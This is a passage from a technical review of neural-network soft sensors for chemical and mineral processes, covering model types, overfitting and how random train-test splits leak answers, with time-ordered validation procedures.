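The software that Bonavita and Matsko describe used genetic algorithms instead of gradients to train the network. These algorithms generate many sets of weights, keep the best and recombine them. They argue that neural networks appeal to engineers because nobody has to decide in advance whether to include a square, a logarithm or a product of two measurements in the model.

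### When the past matters

Past readings help account for both travel time and the hours a large vessel takes to respond to a change. The simplest way to include them is to give a feedforward network the readings from several earlier times as extra inputs. The network then has to learn separate weights for each measurement at each time.

A convolutional network keeps the number of weights down by applying the same small set, called a filter, at each position along the time axis. For example, a filter with weights of −1, 0 and +1 turns three successive temperatures of 95.0, 94.5 and 94.0 °C into −1.0 °C, the change from the first reading to the last. The same filter can detect such a change anywhere in the record. Training finds the weights of many such filters.

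A recurrent network processes the readings in order and carries a summary of the past, the hidden state *h*, from one step to the next:

$$h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b)$$

*W* and *U* are tables of weights that stay the same at every step, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a single unit has no tanh and at each step keeps 0.8 of its old state and adds 0.2 of the new reading. If the reading suddenly rises by one degree, the state has risen by 0.20 after one step, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.89 after ten, much as the contents of a stirred tank gradually take on the composition of a new feed. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a recurrent network with adjustable gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep.

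Attention, which the sugar-plant network used to weight upstream readings, lets the weights change with the situation. The network turns a score *s* for each past moment into a share, and the shares add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention scores of 0, 1 and 2 give shares of 9, 24 and 67%. The shares change with the scores, so they can adjust when a falling flow lengthens the transport delay, whereas the weights of a feedforward network apply to fixed delays. Transformers are networks built mainly from attention. *Slack More, Predict Better* mentions a Transformer model for a sulphur recovery unit and a recurrent model for potassium chloride flotation.

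### More weights than laboratory results

Take 20 measurements at ten past times, which makes 200 inputs, and a feedforward network with 50 hidden units. It needs 200 × 50 weights for the inputs, 50 constants, 50 output weights and one final constant, a total of 10,101. The alternatives also need thousands:

| Model for 20 measurements at ten times | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 201 |
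| Convolutional network, 50 filters spanning three times each, averaged over time | 3,101 |
| Recurrent network, 50 units | 3,601 |
| Feedforward network, 50 units | 10,101 |
| LSTM, 50 units | 14,251 |

A unit with one sample a day produces at most 730 laboratory results in two years, and fewer once engineers have removed shutdowns and rejected samples. The feedforward network then has about 14 adjustable numbers for every result, so it can reproduce the training results almost perfectly without having learned how the process works. Even a million temperature readings from the plant do not help by themselves, because the network needs the laboratory results to learn how temperature relates to the product.

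In *Nonlinear Data-driven Process Modelling using Slow Feature Analysis and Neural Networks*, Corrigan and Zhang found that adding earlier measurements as inputs made a feedforward network's estimates of melt index worse. They had 31 days of records from a polypropylene plant in China, with 30 measurements every half hour and a melt index every two hours, or about 370 laboratory results. They developed their networks on the first 55% of the record and tested them on the rest. With only the current measurements as inputs, the network had a test RMSE of 16.9. Adding the measurements from half an hour earlier raised it to 26.6, and adding those from an hour earlier as well raised it to 33.0. The earlier measurements should have contained useful information, but each set added 30 inputs without adding any laboratory results to train on.

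The number of weights doesn't by itself determine whether a network overfits, because a strong penalty on large weights can keep most of them close to zero. Corrigan and Zhang used both a penalty and early stopping, and report that they couldn't get good results on the later data without the penalty. Even with it, the extra inputs weren't useful.

### Reducing what the network has to learn

One remedy is to condense the measurements before they reach the network. Corrigan and Zhang used slow feature analysis, which finds weighted sums of the measurements that change as slowly as possible. They chose slow sums because noise changes quickly and the state of a plant changes slowly. Replacing the 30 measurements with the 11 slowest sums reduced the RMSE on the later data from 16.9 to 13.7. Adding measurements from more than half an hour back made this model worse too. Corrigan and Zhang compared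 18 combinations of method and time span on the same later data, so the best one's error would probably be somewhat higher on new data.

Neural latent-variable models use neural networks to condense the measurements into a few hidden variables. One network describes how the hidden variables produce the measurements and the quality variable, and a second infers the hidden variables from the measurements. Because many hidden states may fit the same measurements, the second network gives a probability distribution, usually a bell curve. *Slack More, Predict Better* shows the weakness of using a bell curve with a toy problem in which the correct distribution has two peaks, at −2 and +2, which no single bell curve can match. The paper's method moves the distribution step by step towards the correct one, without fixing its shape beforehand, and then trains the networks on the result.

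Knowledge of physics can also reduce the number of possible answers. Lawrence and colleagues describe physics-informed networks, whose training includes conservation laws as extra constraints. For the column, the loss could include a penalty whenever the butane in the two products does not add up to the butane in the feed:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=\mu\,(Fz-Dy-B\hat{x})^2$$

The constant *μ* sets the strength of the penalty, *x̂* is the network's estimate for the bottom product, and the other symbols are the flows and compositions from the mass balance. The penalty needs no laboratory result for the bottom product, so it can apply to every minute of the record. But errors in *z* and *y* still carry over into the estimate, as they do in the mass balance. Engineers can also build physical knowledge into the network by constraining the signs of its weights during training. In the two-unit example,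 both temperature weights are negative and both output weights are positive, so the estimate always falls when the tray gets hotter.

A third way to use physics is to calculate extra inputs. Nakaya and Li, in *Physical-Statistical Hybrid Model for MIRROR PLANT*, describe a process that makes hydrogen from methane. They could not write physical equations for the traces of carbon monoxide left after the last reactor, so they used a statistical model. It became more accurate when they added gas compositions calculated by a simulator of the earlier stages. Bonavita and Matsko had less success at a refinery, where calculated flow ratios and heat loads barely improved their networks, perhaps because the networks already received the measurements used to calculate them.

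### Learning from minutes without a laboratory result

Semi-supervised learning also uses plant measurements from times when nobody took a sample. Cao and colleagues describe a version in which the loss includes a penalty if adding a little random noise to the inputs changes the estimate. Calculating this penalty does not require the true value, and the penalty favours smooth relations between inputs and estimate over jagged ones.

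Esche, Talis and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes*, tested another version on simulations of two plants, where they knew the true quality at every second. One plant has a reactor, a decanter and a distillation column, and the other makes bioethanol from starch. Each simulation ran for 1,000 hours and gave 3.6 million readings of every measurement, but the models received only 10, 100, 300 or 1,000 quality values. The model was a network whose output fed a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a variance along with each estimate. The semi-supervised loss also penalised the variance at times without a quality value:

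$$L=\frac{1}{n}L_{\text{labelled}}+\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})$$

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of times with and without a quality value, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty.

With 300 quality values from the first plant, the best semi-supervised model had an RMSE 53 to 86% lower than the same network trained without the penalty in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, its RMSE was 38% higher. For the bioethanol plant, the reductions were 8 to 37%. These results use the best of three values of *α* in each comparison, but plant staff would have to choose the value without knowing the test errors. In the comparison where even the best value increased the error, the worst made it almost five times as large as without the penalty.

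Esche and colleagues then compared the estimates with the true values over all 1,000 hours of the bioethanol simulation. A model trained on 100 quality values matched the steady periods almost perfectly but missed the movements between them. The models did best when their training inputs came only from steady periods. Esche and colleagues say this is because the few quality values contain no information about how a disturbance travels through the plant. Penalising the variance makes the estimates steadier but cannot supply that information. They conclude that accurate estimates of the dynamics are not realistic with this approach, and suggest measuring the quality more often or adding a model of the plant's dynamics.

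For the hypothetical column, such a soft sensor would estimate the butane well while it stayed at 1.8%, when the operator could have relied on the last laboratory result anyway. It would be least reliable after the feed change at 07:30. As with misaligned training data, weeks of steady operation could keep the RMSE low despite this weakness.

Cao and colleagues also tried semi-supervised networks on data from a real refinery. They deleted 20% of the target values from the training data, and their best semi-supervised network had an RMSE of 1.146, compared with 1.086 to 1.110 for ordinary networks trained with all the values. They did not train an ordinary network on only the remaining 80%, so we can't tell whether the unlabelled data helped. Their training data, with target values in four of every five rows, also doesn't resemble data from a plant with one laboratory result every 480 minutes.

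### Borrowing from similar units

In transfer learning, engineers start from a model of a similar process unit that has more data. With the 10,101-weight network, they could keep the hidden layer from the first process unit's model and refit only the 50 output weights and the final constant. A few hundred laboratory results are enough to fit these 51 numbers, provided the hidden layer responds to patterns that matter in both process units.

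Kano (2023), in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology*, describes two cases that did not use neural networks. A maker of printer toner had to rebuild its soft sensor whenever the equipment changed, and transfer learning cut the rebuilding time from 40 days to 10, even though the old and new equipment had different numbers and types of instruments. In the second case, researchers used a PLS model built from laboratory and pilot-scale experiments to estimate moisture content in a full-size fluidised-bed granulator, which forms granules from powder suspended in air. They used only measurements whose meaning did not depend on the size of the equipment.

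### Two neural sensors in service

Polymer plants were early users of neural soft sensors. In 2009 Gonzaga and colleagues published one that estimates the viscosity of polyethylene terephthalate, the plastic used in drinks bottles. Corrigan and Zhang cite this work as an example of neural networks in polymerisation. Viscosity suits a soft sensor because it largely determines a polymer's quality, but plants often measure it infrequently and outside the process.

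Bonavita and Matsko describe in more detail an installation from the late 1990s at an Italian refinery. The unit, a delayed coker, heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The coke collects in one of two drums, and every switch between drums upsets the whole unit. The laboratory tested the products once a day. The engineers trained three networks on 300 records, each pairing laboratory data with one-hour averages of the plant measurements at the time of sampling. They kept 13 to 16 of the 40 candidate inputs for each network. A network with 13 inputs and ten hidden units would have 151 adjustable numbers, about half the number of records.

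The estimates were of the temperature at which 95% of a sample has evaporated. After a year in service, the estimate for naphtha, the most important product, was normally within 2 to 3 °C of the laboratory result. A controller used the estimates and could keep running through the drum switches. Bonavita and Matsko worked for ABB, which supplied the control system, and they report no comparison with a linear model. The refinery trusted the estimates enough to take fewer samples, which saved laboratory time but left fewer results to check the estimates against.

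### Linear or neural

Such installations were rare in the best count available, the Japanese survey that also found upkeep to be the main worry of soft-sensor users. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, give the figures, which they collected in 2009 and published in a journal in 2010:

| Process | Linear | Neural | Physical, hybrid or other | Total |
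|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 303 | 0 | 28 | 331 |
| Reaction | 75 | 0 | 11 | 86 |
| Polymerisation | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 392 | 3 | 44 | 439 |

Linear models made up 89% of the total, or 95% excluding the 25 purely physical models. Only 14 of the 19 respondents to the question on soft sensors used them, so the habits of a few companies may have shaped these totals.

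Kano's 2023 article still relies on this survey to describe what happened to neural networks. Many Japanese companies introduced neural soft sensors in the 1990s, he writes, but most of these sensors disappeared. One reason he gives is that a plant has to stay within narrow conditions to make good product, and a linear model is accurate enough over a narrow range. The other is that complex models are troublesome to rebuild when the process changes. He reports that the petroleum and chemical industries still use PLS and other linear methods heavily. The nonlinear methods he sees spreading fast are Gaussian processes and LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

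Urhan and Alakent add that linear models are easier for engineers to interpret and build into a controller. When a process changes often, only the recent data are relevant, and linear models work better on such small datasets.

The main argument for neural networks is that some processes do not stay within a narrow range. A polymer reactor switches between grades, and Nakaya and Li point out that using several catalysts makes its behaviour strongly nonlinear. The survey is consistent with this: all three neural sensors were in polymerisation, and only 12 of that industry's 20 soft sensors were linear. Networks can also use inputs such as video of flotation froth, which no weighted sum of temperatures can replace. The survey's count of installations reflects what companies chose in 2009 with the software and data of the time, not which method is more accurate.

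Recent comparisons of accuracy give conflicting results. Cao and colleagues (2025) estimated the yield of a gasoline component every 15 minutes in the catalytic cracker of a Canadian refinery. They trained the models on data from January 2023 to mid-March 2024 and tested them on the following eleven weeks. The table compares their results with those of the January 2026 study of causal feature selection and those of Zhang and colleagues from October 2026, which also come from tests on data later than the training data.

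| Quality variable | RMSE, linear models | RMSE, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cracker yield (Cao and colleagues) | 1.169 (PLS), 1.074 (linear model with past measurements) | 1.086 (LSTM), 1.110 (attention) |
| Butane in the debutanizer (causal feature selection) | 0.099 | 0.147 |
| Product flow in the sugar plant (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.86 | 5.24 |

At the cracker, the LSTM had a 7% lower error than PLS but did no better than the other linear model. That linear model first combines the measurements at each moment into one sum, then combines the sums from successive moments. With 20 measurements at ten times, each feature built this way needs about 30 weights instead of 200. Cao and colleagues call the method causal, but it chooses the weights by correlation, so it could learn the wrong sign for the reflux just as ordinary regression can. A random forest, which averages many decision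 trees, had an error of 1.075. The reported uncertainties are about 0.03 for most models, so the differences among the best ones mean little. The attention network had the lowest error on the training data, 0.941, which suggests that it overfitted. Cao and colleagues report no persistence baseline, so the table doesn't show how much any of these models improved on repeating the last known yield.

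The network clearly outperformed the linear model at the sugar plant, where there were nearly 23,000 records and the transport delays varied, which a linear model with fixed delays cannot follow. The debutanizer dataset has about 2,400 records. In all three studies, the value to be estimated was available at least every 15 minutes, so none of them tested what happens with only a few hundred laboratory results. The polypropylene and coker networks were built with that few, but neither was compared with a linear model. The published case for using a neural network instead of a well-built linear model is therefore weak for the typical plant with slow laboratory analyses. It is strongest where the process is known to be nonlinear, as in polymerisation.

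## How a random train-test split leaks the answer

Engineers measure a soft sensor's accuracy on rows kept out of its training. The three studies that compared linear and neural models used a time-ordered split, training on the earlier part of the record and testing on the later part. A random split assigns each row to training or testing by chance, regardless of its date. This works well when the rows are independent, but in a plant record each row is nearly identical to the one before it.

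A random split therefore puts near-copies of almost every test row into the training data. This is a form of leakage, which means that the model gets information it would not have in use. A soft sensor can then get an almost perfect score by reproducing the values in the near-copies, even if it would be useless the next day. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* keeps the samples in time order specifically to avoid this.

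### 180 rows an hour

The public iron-ore flotation dataset, in which silica is the quality variable, shows how the leak works. According to OpenML, the file has 737,453 rows but only 4,097 distinct times, because the timestamps give only the hour. That makes 180 rows an hour, one every 20 seconds. A notebook by Best, in *Metals in Focus*, prints some of them. These are the first five rows for 1 June 2017:

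| Row | pH of the pulp | Level in flotation column 5 | Silica in the concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.55029 | 522.585 | 1.73% |
| 2 | 9.55201 | 497.841 | 1.73% |
| 3 | 9.55373 | 473.097 | 1.73% |
| 4 | 9.55544 | 455.752 | 1.73% |
| 5 | 9.55716 | 475.140 | 1.73% |

Suppose the third row goes into the test set and the other four into training. A flexible model can fit the training rows by estimating 1.73% silica whenever the pH is between 9.552 and 9.556. Its estimate for the third row is then exactly right, although the model has found no relation between pH and silica that would hold on another day.

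With a random 75/25 split, each of the 179 other rows from a test row's hour has a 75% chance of going into training, so a test row has on average 179 × 0.75, or about 134, training rows from its own hour. The chance that at least one of the two rows next to it is in training is 1 − 0.25², or 94%. The test set contains about 184,000 rows, but practically every hour in it also appears in the training data.

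### How the silica values behave within the hour

If the file simply repeated one silica value for each hour, it could contain at most 4,097 distinct values. OpenML counts 55,569. Since an hour has at most 180 different values, the silica must change within the hour in a good number of hours:

$$\frac{55{,}569-4{,}097}{179}=287.6$$

That is at least 288 hours, or 7% of the record. The file's description doesn't explain these changes, but someone, or the archive software, probably filled the gaps between laboratory results with straight-line interpolation. The pH column is filled in the same way, since it rises by 0.0017 from each printed row to the next. In other hours, including those that Best prints, the silica value appears to stay constant.

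The answer leaks in both cases. The training data contain the exact answer where the silica value repeats, and where the value moves in small steps, the answer lies between the values of the neighbouring rows.

A model also needs a way to identify which hour a row belongs to, and the inputs provide one. The plant analyses the ore entering the process, and the recorded values rarely change. The file has only 278 distinct values for iron in the feed and 293 for silica, so each value covers about 15 hours on average. Together, the two values narrow a row down to a short part of the record, and slow-moving readings such as pH narrow it down further. Ore composition affects the product, so the feed values are sensible inputs, but a flexible model can also use them as a timestamp.

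### An R-squared of 0.965

In *Developing a data-driven soft sensor to predict silicate impurity*, Pural (2023) trained three models on this dataset. The 21 inputs were the feed analyses, the reagent flows, the pulp properties, and the air flows and levels of the flotation columns. They did not include past silica values. Pural trained the models on a random 75% of the rows and tested them on the rest. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign.

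| Model | R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.153 | 1.213 |
| Neural network | 0.886 | 0.243 |
| Random forest | 0.965 | 0.089 |

The ridge model's mean absolute error cannot be right, because it is larger than the model's RMSE, which is impossible. The silica values have a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so an R-squared of 0.153 implies an RMSE of about 1.0.

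The models rank in order of how much detail they can store. Ridge regression has 22 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the silica values of 4,097 hours, so near-copies hardly help it. The neural network takes 11 weighted sums of the inputs and has three hidden layers of 500 units, which gives it 507,501 adjustable numbers, more than 120 for every hour in the file.

A random forest can store even more. Each of its trees sorts the training rows into smaller and smaller groups, using thresholds such as "pH above 9.552", and estimates a new row's silica as the average for the group it falls into. Of the settings Pural tried, he kept the deepest trees and the smallest groups, with as few as two rows each. He compared the settings by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as a test set. Those parts came from the same randomly drawn rows, so the comparison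 probably leaked too and favoured the trees that stored the most detail.

The feed analyses were the forest's most important inputs, which Pural takes as evidence that the silica in the product depends strongly on the ore. That may be true, but the ranking would look the same if the forest used the feed analyses to identify which part of the record a row came from.

In a second study of the same dataset, *Quality Prediction in Process of Flotation Plant*, Ahmed and Pourrahimian included the date among the inputs. They reduced the data to one row every two minutes and trained boosted decision trees, which reached an R-squared of 0.91 for silica. They do not say whether they split the rows randomly or by date. The two most important inputs were the month and the day, which they interpret as a seasonal effect. However, the record runs from 10 March to 9 September 2017, so no month repeats and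 a yearly pattern cannot be established from it. If "day" means the day of the month, the two inputs together identify the date. The model could then estimate silica roughly from training rows with the same date if the split was random, but not if it was time-ordered, because the test dates would be new.

### The persistence baseline

Testing on later data removes the near-copies, but a high R-squared can still be misleading if the quality variable changes slowly. A soft sensor should at least outperform the persistence baseline, which repeats the last known laboratory result and needs no model or plant measurements.

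Theil's U2 compares the two directly. It divides the typical error of the model by the typical error of persistence:

$$U_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{N}(\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_{t=2}^{N}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

Persistence has a U2 of 1, and a model with a U2 above 1 does worse than it. The four samples used earlier to illustrate the RMSE contained 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.7% butane, and the estimates were 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7%. Without the first sample, which has no predecessor, the squared errors of the estimates add up to 0.04. The squared changes from one sample to the next add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.29. U2 is the square root of 0.04/0.29, or 0.37, so the typical error of the estimates is a little over a third of persistence's.

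Basilio, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Silica grade forecast in flotation processes*, applied this test to the public dataset and to records from a private mining company. They kept only the first row of each hour in the public file, trained on the first 80% of the record and tested on the last 20%. One set of models forecast the next silica value from past silica alone, using the last six values and some moving averages, while a second set also received the plant measurements.

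| Method and inputs | Public: R-squared | Public: mean absolute error | Public: U2 | Private: R-squared | Private: mean absolute error | Private: U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Random forest, past silica | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Random forest, past silica and plant measurements | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
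| LSTM, past silica | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, past silica and plant measurements | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.03 | −0.19 | 1.17 | 1.81 |

On the public dataset, the random forest scored 0.66, compared with 0.965 in Pural's test. The LSTM scored 0.67 with past silica alone. Persistence scored 0.63. It had the lowest mean absolute error of all, but its RMSE was slightly higher than the random forest's, 0.72 against 0.69. Because RMSE gives large errors more weight, this suggests that persistence was nearly exact while the silica was steady and far off when it jumped.

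Some algebra shows how little the forest had learned. If successive silica values have a correlation *ρ* and a variance *s*², the average squared change between them is 2*s*²(1 − *ρ*). The R-squared of persistence is therefore

$$R^2 \approx 1-\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{s^2}=2\rho-1$$

An R-squared of 0.63 corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of 0.815. A slightly better forecast moves the last value 18.5% of the way back towards the long-run average. Its R-squared is about *ρ*², or 0.66, if the average and the correlation stay the same in training and testing. So a formula with two constants should do about as well as the random forest did with all the plant measurements.

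At the private plant, persistence beat every tree-based model that received only past silica measurements. The LSTM did much better, with a U2 of 0.76, but its errors had a nonzero average and were correlated from one forecast to the next, so it had missed some regular patterns.

When Basilio and colleagues added the plant measurements to this LSTM, its R-squared fell to −0.19, which is worse than always guessing the average. They don't explain why. The network may have overfitted, as the melt-index network did when Corrigan and Zhang added inputs without adding laboratory results, or some measurements may have moved outside their earlier range during the test period. A random split would probably have hidden either problem.

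The good result with past silica alone is of limited use to an operator, because a model without plant measurements gets no new information until the next laboratory result arrives. At the hypothetical column, it could not have responded to the feed change at 07:30. Plant measurements make a soft sensor worth having, but in these tests they helped the forest only at the private plant and made the LSTM worse at both plants.

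### Changing only the split

The two studies differ in more than the split, so the difference between 0.965 and 0.66 does not measure the leak. Pural estimated the current silica value from rows 20 seconds apart, without using past silica values. Basilio and colleagues used past silica values and hourly rows to forecast the next hour's value. Using past silica should make the task easier, but forecasting an hour ahead should make it harder. Pural's test rows also come from the whole record, while those of Basilio and colleagues come only from its last fifth. Even the hourly test may leak a little. If some silica values lie on a straight line between one laboratory result and the next, they contain information about a result that the plant did not yet have.

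A cleaner experiment keeps the data, inputs and models the same and changes only the split. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, using records taken every second on a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. The models estimated the ship's fuel flow from its speed, draught and trim and from the wind and waves. Both splits put 80% of the records into training.

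| Model | R-squared, random split | R-squared, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With the random split, the random forest looked best, with an RMSE of 17 litres an hour against 77 for ridge regression. On later data, the ranking reversed, with an RMSE of 188 for the forest and 65 for ridge regression. Pural also ranked the forest first and ridge regression last. The split could explain his ranking too, although his results aren't enough to tell.

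The usual checks did not reveal the leak. Chittamuru and colleagues repeated the random split ten times, and each model's RMSE hardly changed. Every random split has the same leak, so repeating it only made a misleading RMSE look more certain. The training and test scores also agreed closely, which engineers normally take as a sign that a model has not overfitted.

Losing the near-copies explains only part of the drop. A time-ordered split also tests the models under conditions that may be new to them, and a random forest cannot produce estimates outside the range of its training data. In a later test in the same study, the forest's estimates stayed between about 450 and 850 litres an hour, while the true flow ranged from about 230 to 1,150. A soft sensor also faces new conditions in use, so the lower score is the relevant one, but it reflects both the loss of near-copies and the change in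 conditions.

*AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) reports a similar drop in a classification task. A random forest assigned water-quality classes to sensor readings taken every one or two seconds. Using the same eight inputs, it scored 0.976 out of 1 with a random split and 0.341 with a time-ordered one. This is weaker evidence of leakage because a fixed rule had calculated the classes from those same inputs, so a model could score well on a random split by reproducing the rule, even without near-copies in the training data.

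The leak can also be small. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a tree-based model had an error of 11.02% when the researchers shuffled the rows and 11.6 to 11.7% in three tests that respected time order. With only weather forecasts and similar inputs, the four errors were within 0.25 percentage points of each other. The gap appeared mainly when the inputs included past values and daily figures that neighbouring hours share. Chittamuru and colleagues argue that the leak grows with the sampling rate and matters little for daily records.

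How much a random split leaks therefore depends mainly on how engineers build the training table. If the table has one row for each of the column's laboratory results, neighbouring rows are eight hours apart and the split leaks relatively little. If engineers instead forward-fill each result into 480 one-minute rows, then for every test row, a random 75/25 split puts about 359 rows with the same laboratory value in the training set.

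Near-copies also arise when a network takes a window of past readings as input. A three-hour window at 20-second intervals contains 540 readings, and the window that starts 20 seconds later shares 539 of them. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes how random splitting puts such overlapping windows in both the training and test sets. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, the resulting inflation of test scores grows with the length of the window and the similarity of successive readings.

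Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a related effect on LSTM networks. They compared dividing the data before building the windows with building the windows first, which lets windows reach across the boundary. The order changed the RMSE by up to 20.5% in tenfold cross-validation, and the effect was largest for long histories. The random forest on the ship lost far more accuracy, but this experiment covers only leakage through the windows.

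### When the last result is itself late

The test by Basilio and colleagues assumes that the previous hour's silica value is available when the model makes its forecast, which may not be true at a real plant. According to the master's thesis *Machine Learning-based Quality Prediction in the Froth Flotation Process of Mining*, the laboratory test usually takes more than two hours. At noon, the newest result would then be from the 09:00 sample, because the result for the 10:00 sample would not arrive until shortly after noon.

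A persistence forecast based on the previous hour's value would use a measurement that the operator does not yet have. The random forest and the LSTM used the same value, so the published comparison between them and persistence is still fair. But all the scores are probably too high for a plant where that measurement arrives too late to use.

The correlation of 0.815 gives a rough idea of how much too high. Suppose that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every additional hour:

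| Age of the newest known result | R-squared of persistence | R-squared after moving the value towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 hours | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The real decline may be slower, because the ore feed can stay similar for half a day. Still, persistence is a weak baseline when results are late, and a model can beat it largely by guessing closer to the average. With a three-hour delay, a soft sensor with an R-squared of 0.29 would have a U2 of 0.88 against persistence, even if it ignored every plant measurement. A forecast that moves the last known value towards the average is then a better baseline.

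In a fair test, persistence and the soft sensor may both use every laboratory result that has arrived by the time of the estimate, and no others. This rule does not change the test at the hypothetical column, because the result for the 06:00 sample arrives at 08:00, before the next sample at 14:00. It matters wherever the analysis takes longer than the interval between samples. Current temperatures and flows should also help the most at such plants, but Basilio and colleagues did not test a longer delay, so their results do not show whether a soft sensor would outperform persistence there.

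## Testing on later data

To find out how a soft sensor would perform next month, an engineer can build it using only the data available on a past date and compare its estimates with the laboratory results that came later. Repeating this for several dates shows how much the sensor's accuracy depends on the period.

### The procedure

Each laboratory result has a sample time *s* and a result time, which is later by the laboratory delay *d*. Let *w* be the length of the input window, counted back from the sample time to the oldest plant measurement that the estimate uses. For a cut-off time *c*, row *i* may go into the training set and row *j* into the test set if

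$$s_i + d \le c \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_j - w \ge c$$

The first condition means that the training row's laboratory result had arrived by the cut-off. The second means that all the test row's inputs date from after the cut-off. Together they give *s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ ≥ *w* + *d*, so the gap between the training and test rows is at least as long as the input window plus the laboratory delay.

The whole test then runs as follows:

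1. Sort the rows by sample time and choose a cut-off.
2. Put every row that meets the first condition into the training set.
3. Set the scaling and the outlier limits, fill in missing readings and select the inputs, using only data from before the cut-off.
4. Tune settings such as the number of hidden units by dividing the training rows at a still earlier cut-off, with the same gap.
5. Fit the model to all the training rows and freeze it.
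6. Estimate the quality variable for the test rows and compare the errors with those of the persistence baseline.
7. Move the cut-off forward and repeat from step 2.

Steps 1 to 6 give a single time-ordered split. Step 7 extends this to a rolling test, in which the training set grows each time.

Suppose the butane network uses the last six hours of plant measurements, and the record begins on 1 July 2024. The laboratory delay is two hours, so the gap must be at least eight hours. With cut-offs at 07:00 on the first day of a month, the schedule looks like this:

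| Purpose | Cut-off (07:00) | Training results | Test samples | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 1 April 2025 | 822 | 1 April, 14:00, to 30 June | 272 |
| First test | 1 July 2025 | 1,095 | 1 July, 14:00, to 31 July | 92 |
| Second test | 1 August 2025 | 1,188 | 1 August, 14:00, to 31 August | 92 |
| Third test | 1 September 2025 | 1,281 | 1 September, 14:00, to 30 September | 89 |
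| Live trial | 1 October 2025 | 1,371 | 1 October, 14:00, to 31 December | 275 |

The first test leaves out the 06:00 sample from 1 July. Its result arrives at 08:00, too late for training, and its inputs date from before the cut-off, so it can't be used for testing either. It joins the training set in August.

*Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) applies the same rule to temperature and humidity inside containers. The study ran 16 monthly tests, and the training set included only data from journey legs completed before the cut-off.

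Step 4 matters because a random split inside the training data brings the leak back, as it probably did in the cross-validation of the flotation forest. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) examined models that predict failures of computing jobs and disks, and found that splitting training and validation data by time significantly reduced leakage.

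The inputs also have to be available when the estimate is due. In the icebreaker study, Chittamuru and colleagues replaced the ship's speed through the water with its speed over ground, the only speed known before departure. The share of estimates within 15% of the true fuel flow fell from about 90% to 83%. A soft sensor has the same problem if one of its inputs is a feed analysis that takes the laboratory several hours.

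### How much the gap matters

When the test data always come after the training data, the gap affects few rows. In Albelali and Ahmed's basic set-up, letting input windows cross the boundary between training and test data lowered the RMSE by only 0.16% with a single split, but by 3.68% in tenfold cross-validation, which has many more boundaries.

The laboratory delay is the more important part of the gap, because ignoring it would give the model results that the plant did not yet have. Ignoring the input window is less serious, because a newly installed soft sensor also starts with inputs that overlap its last training rows. This overlap matters more when the test period is short. In *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling*, the inputs reach back up to 100 samples and the 598 test samples follow directly after the training data, so the strict rule would remove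 the first 100 test samples.

If training data lie on both sides of a test block, the block needs a gap on each side. Statisticians call this hv-blocked cross-validation, and *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) lists it among several variants. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* instead cuts the raw signal into separate chunks before building any windows, so no reading can appear in both the training and test sets. Neither method by itself ensures that the test data are later than the training data.

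### Why one test period is not enough

Es Sellami, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, tested models on daily records from a drinking-water plant that pushes water through membranes to remove salt. From eight inputs, such as pressures and the conductivity of the incoming water, the models estimated the flow and conductivity of the water leaving the second stage. Conductivity indicates how much salt remains. The models were a ridge regression and three kinds of tree ensemble, with no neural networks. In a rolling test, the researchers retrained a random forest before each of four periods:

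| Test period (2023) | Flow: R-squared | Flow: RMSE (m³/h) | Conductivity: R-squared | Conductivity: RMSE (µS/cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.69 | 13.6 | −0.01 | 72 |
| April to June | 0.05 | 20.5 | −0.21 | 195 |
| July to September | −0.98 | 6.0 | −5.58 | 115 |
| October and November | 0.47 | 6.1 | 0.46 | 74 |

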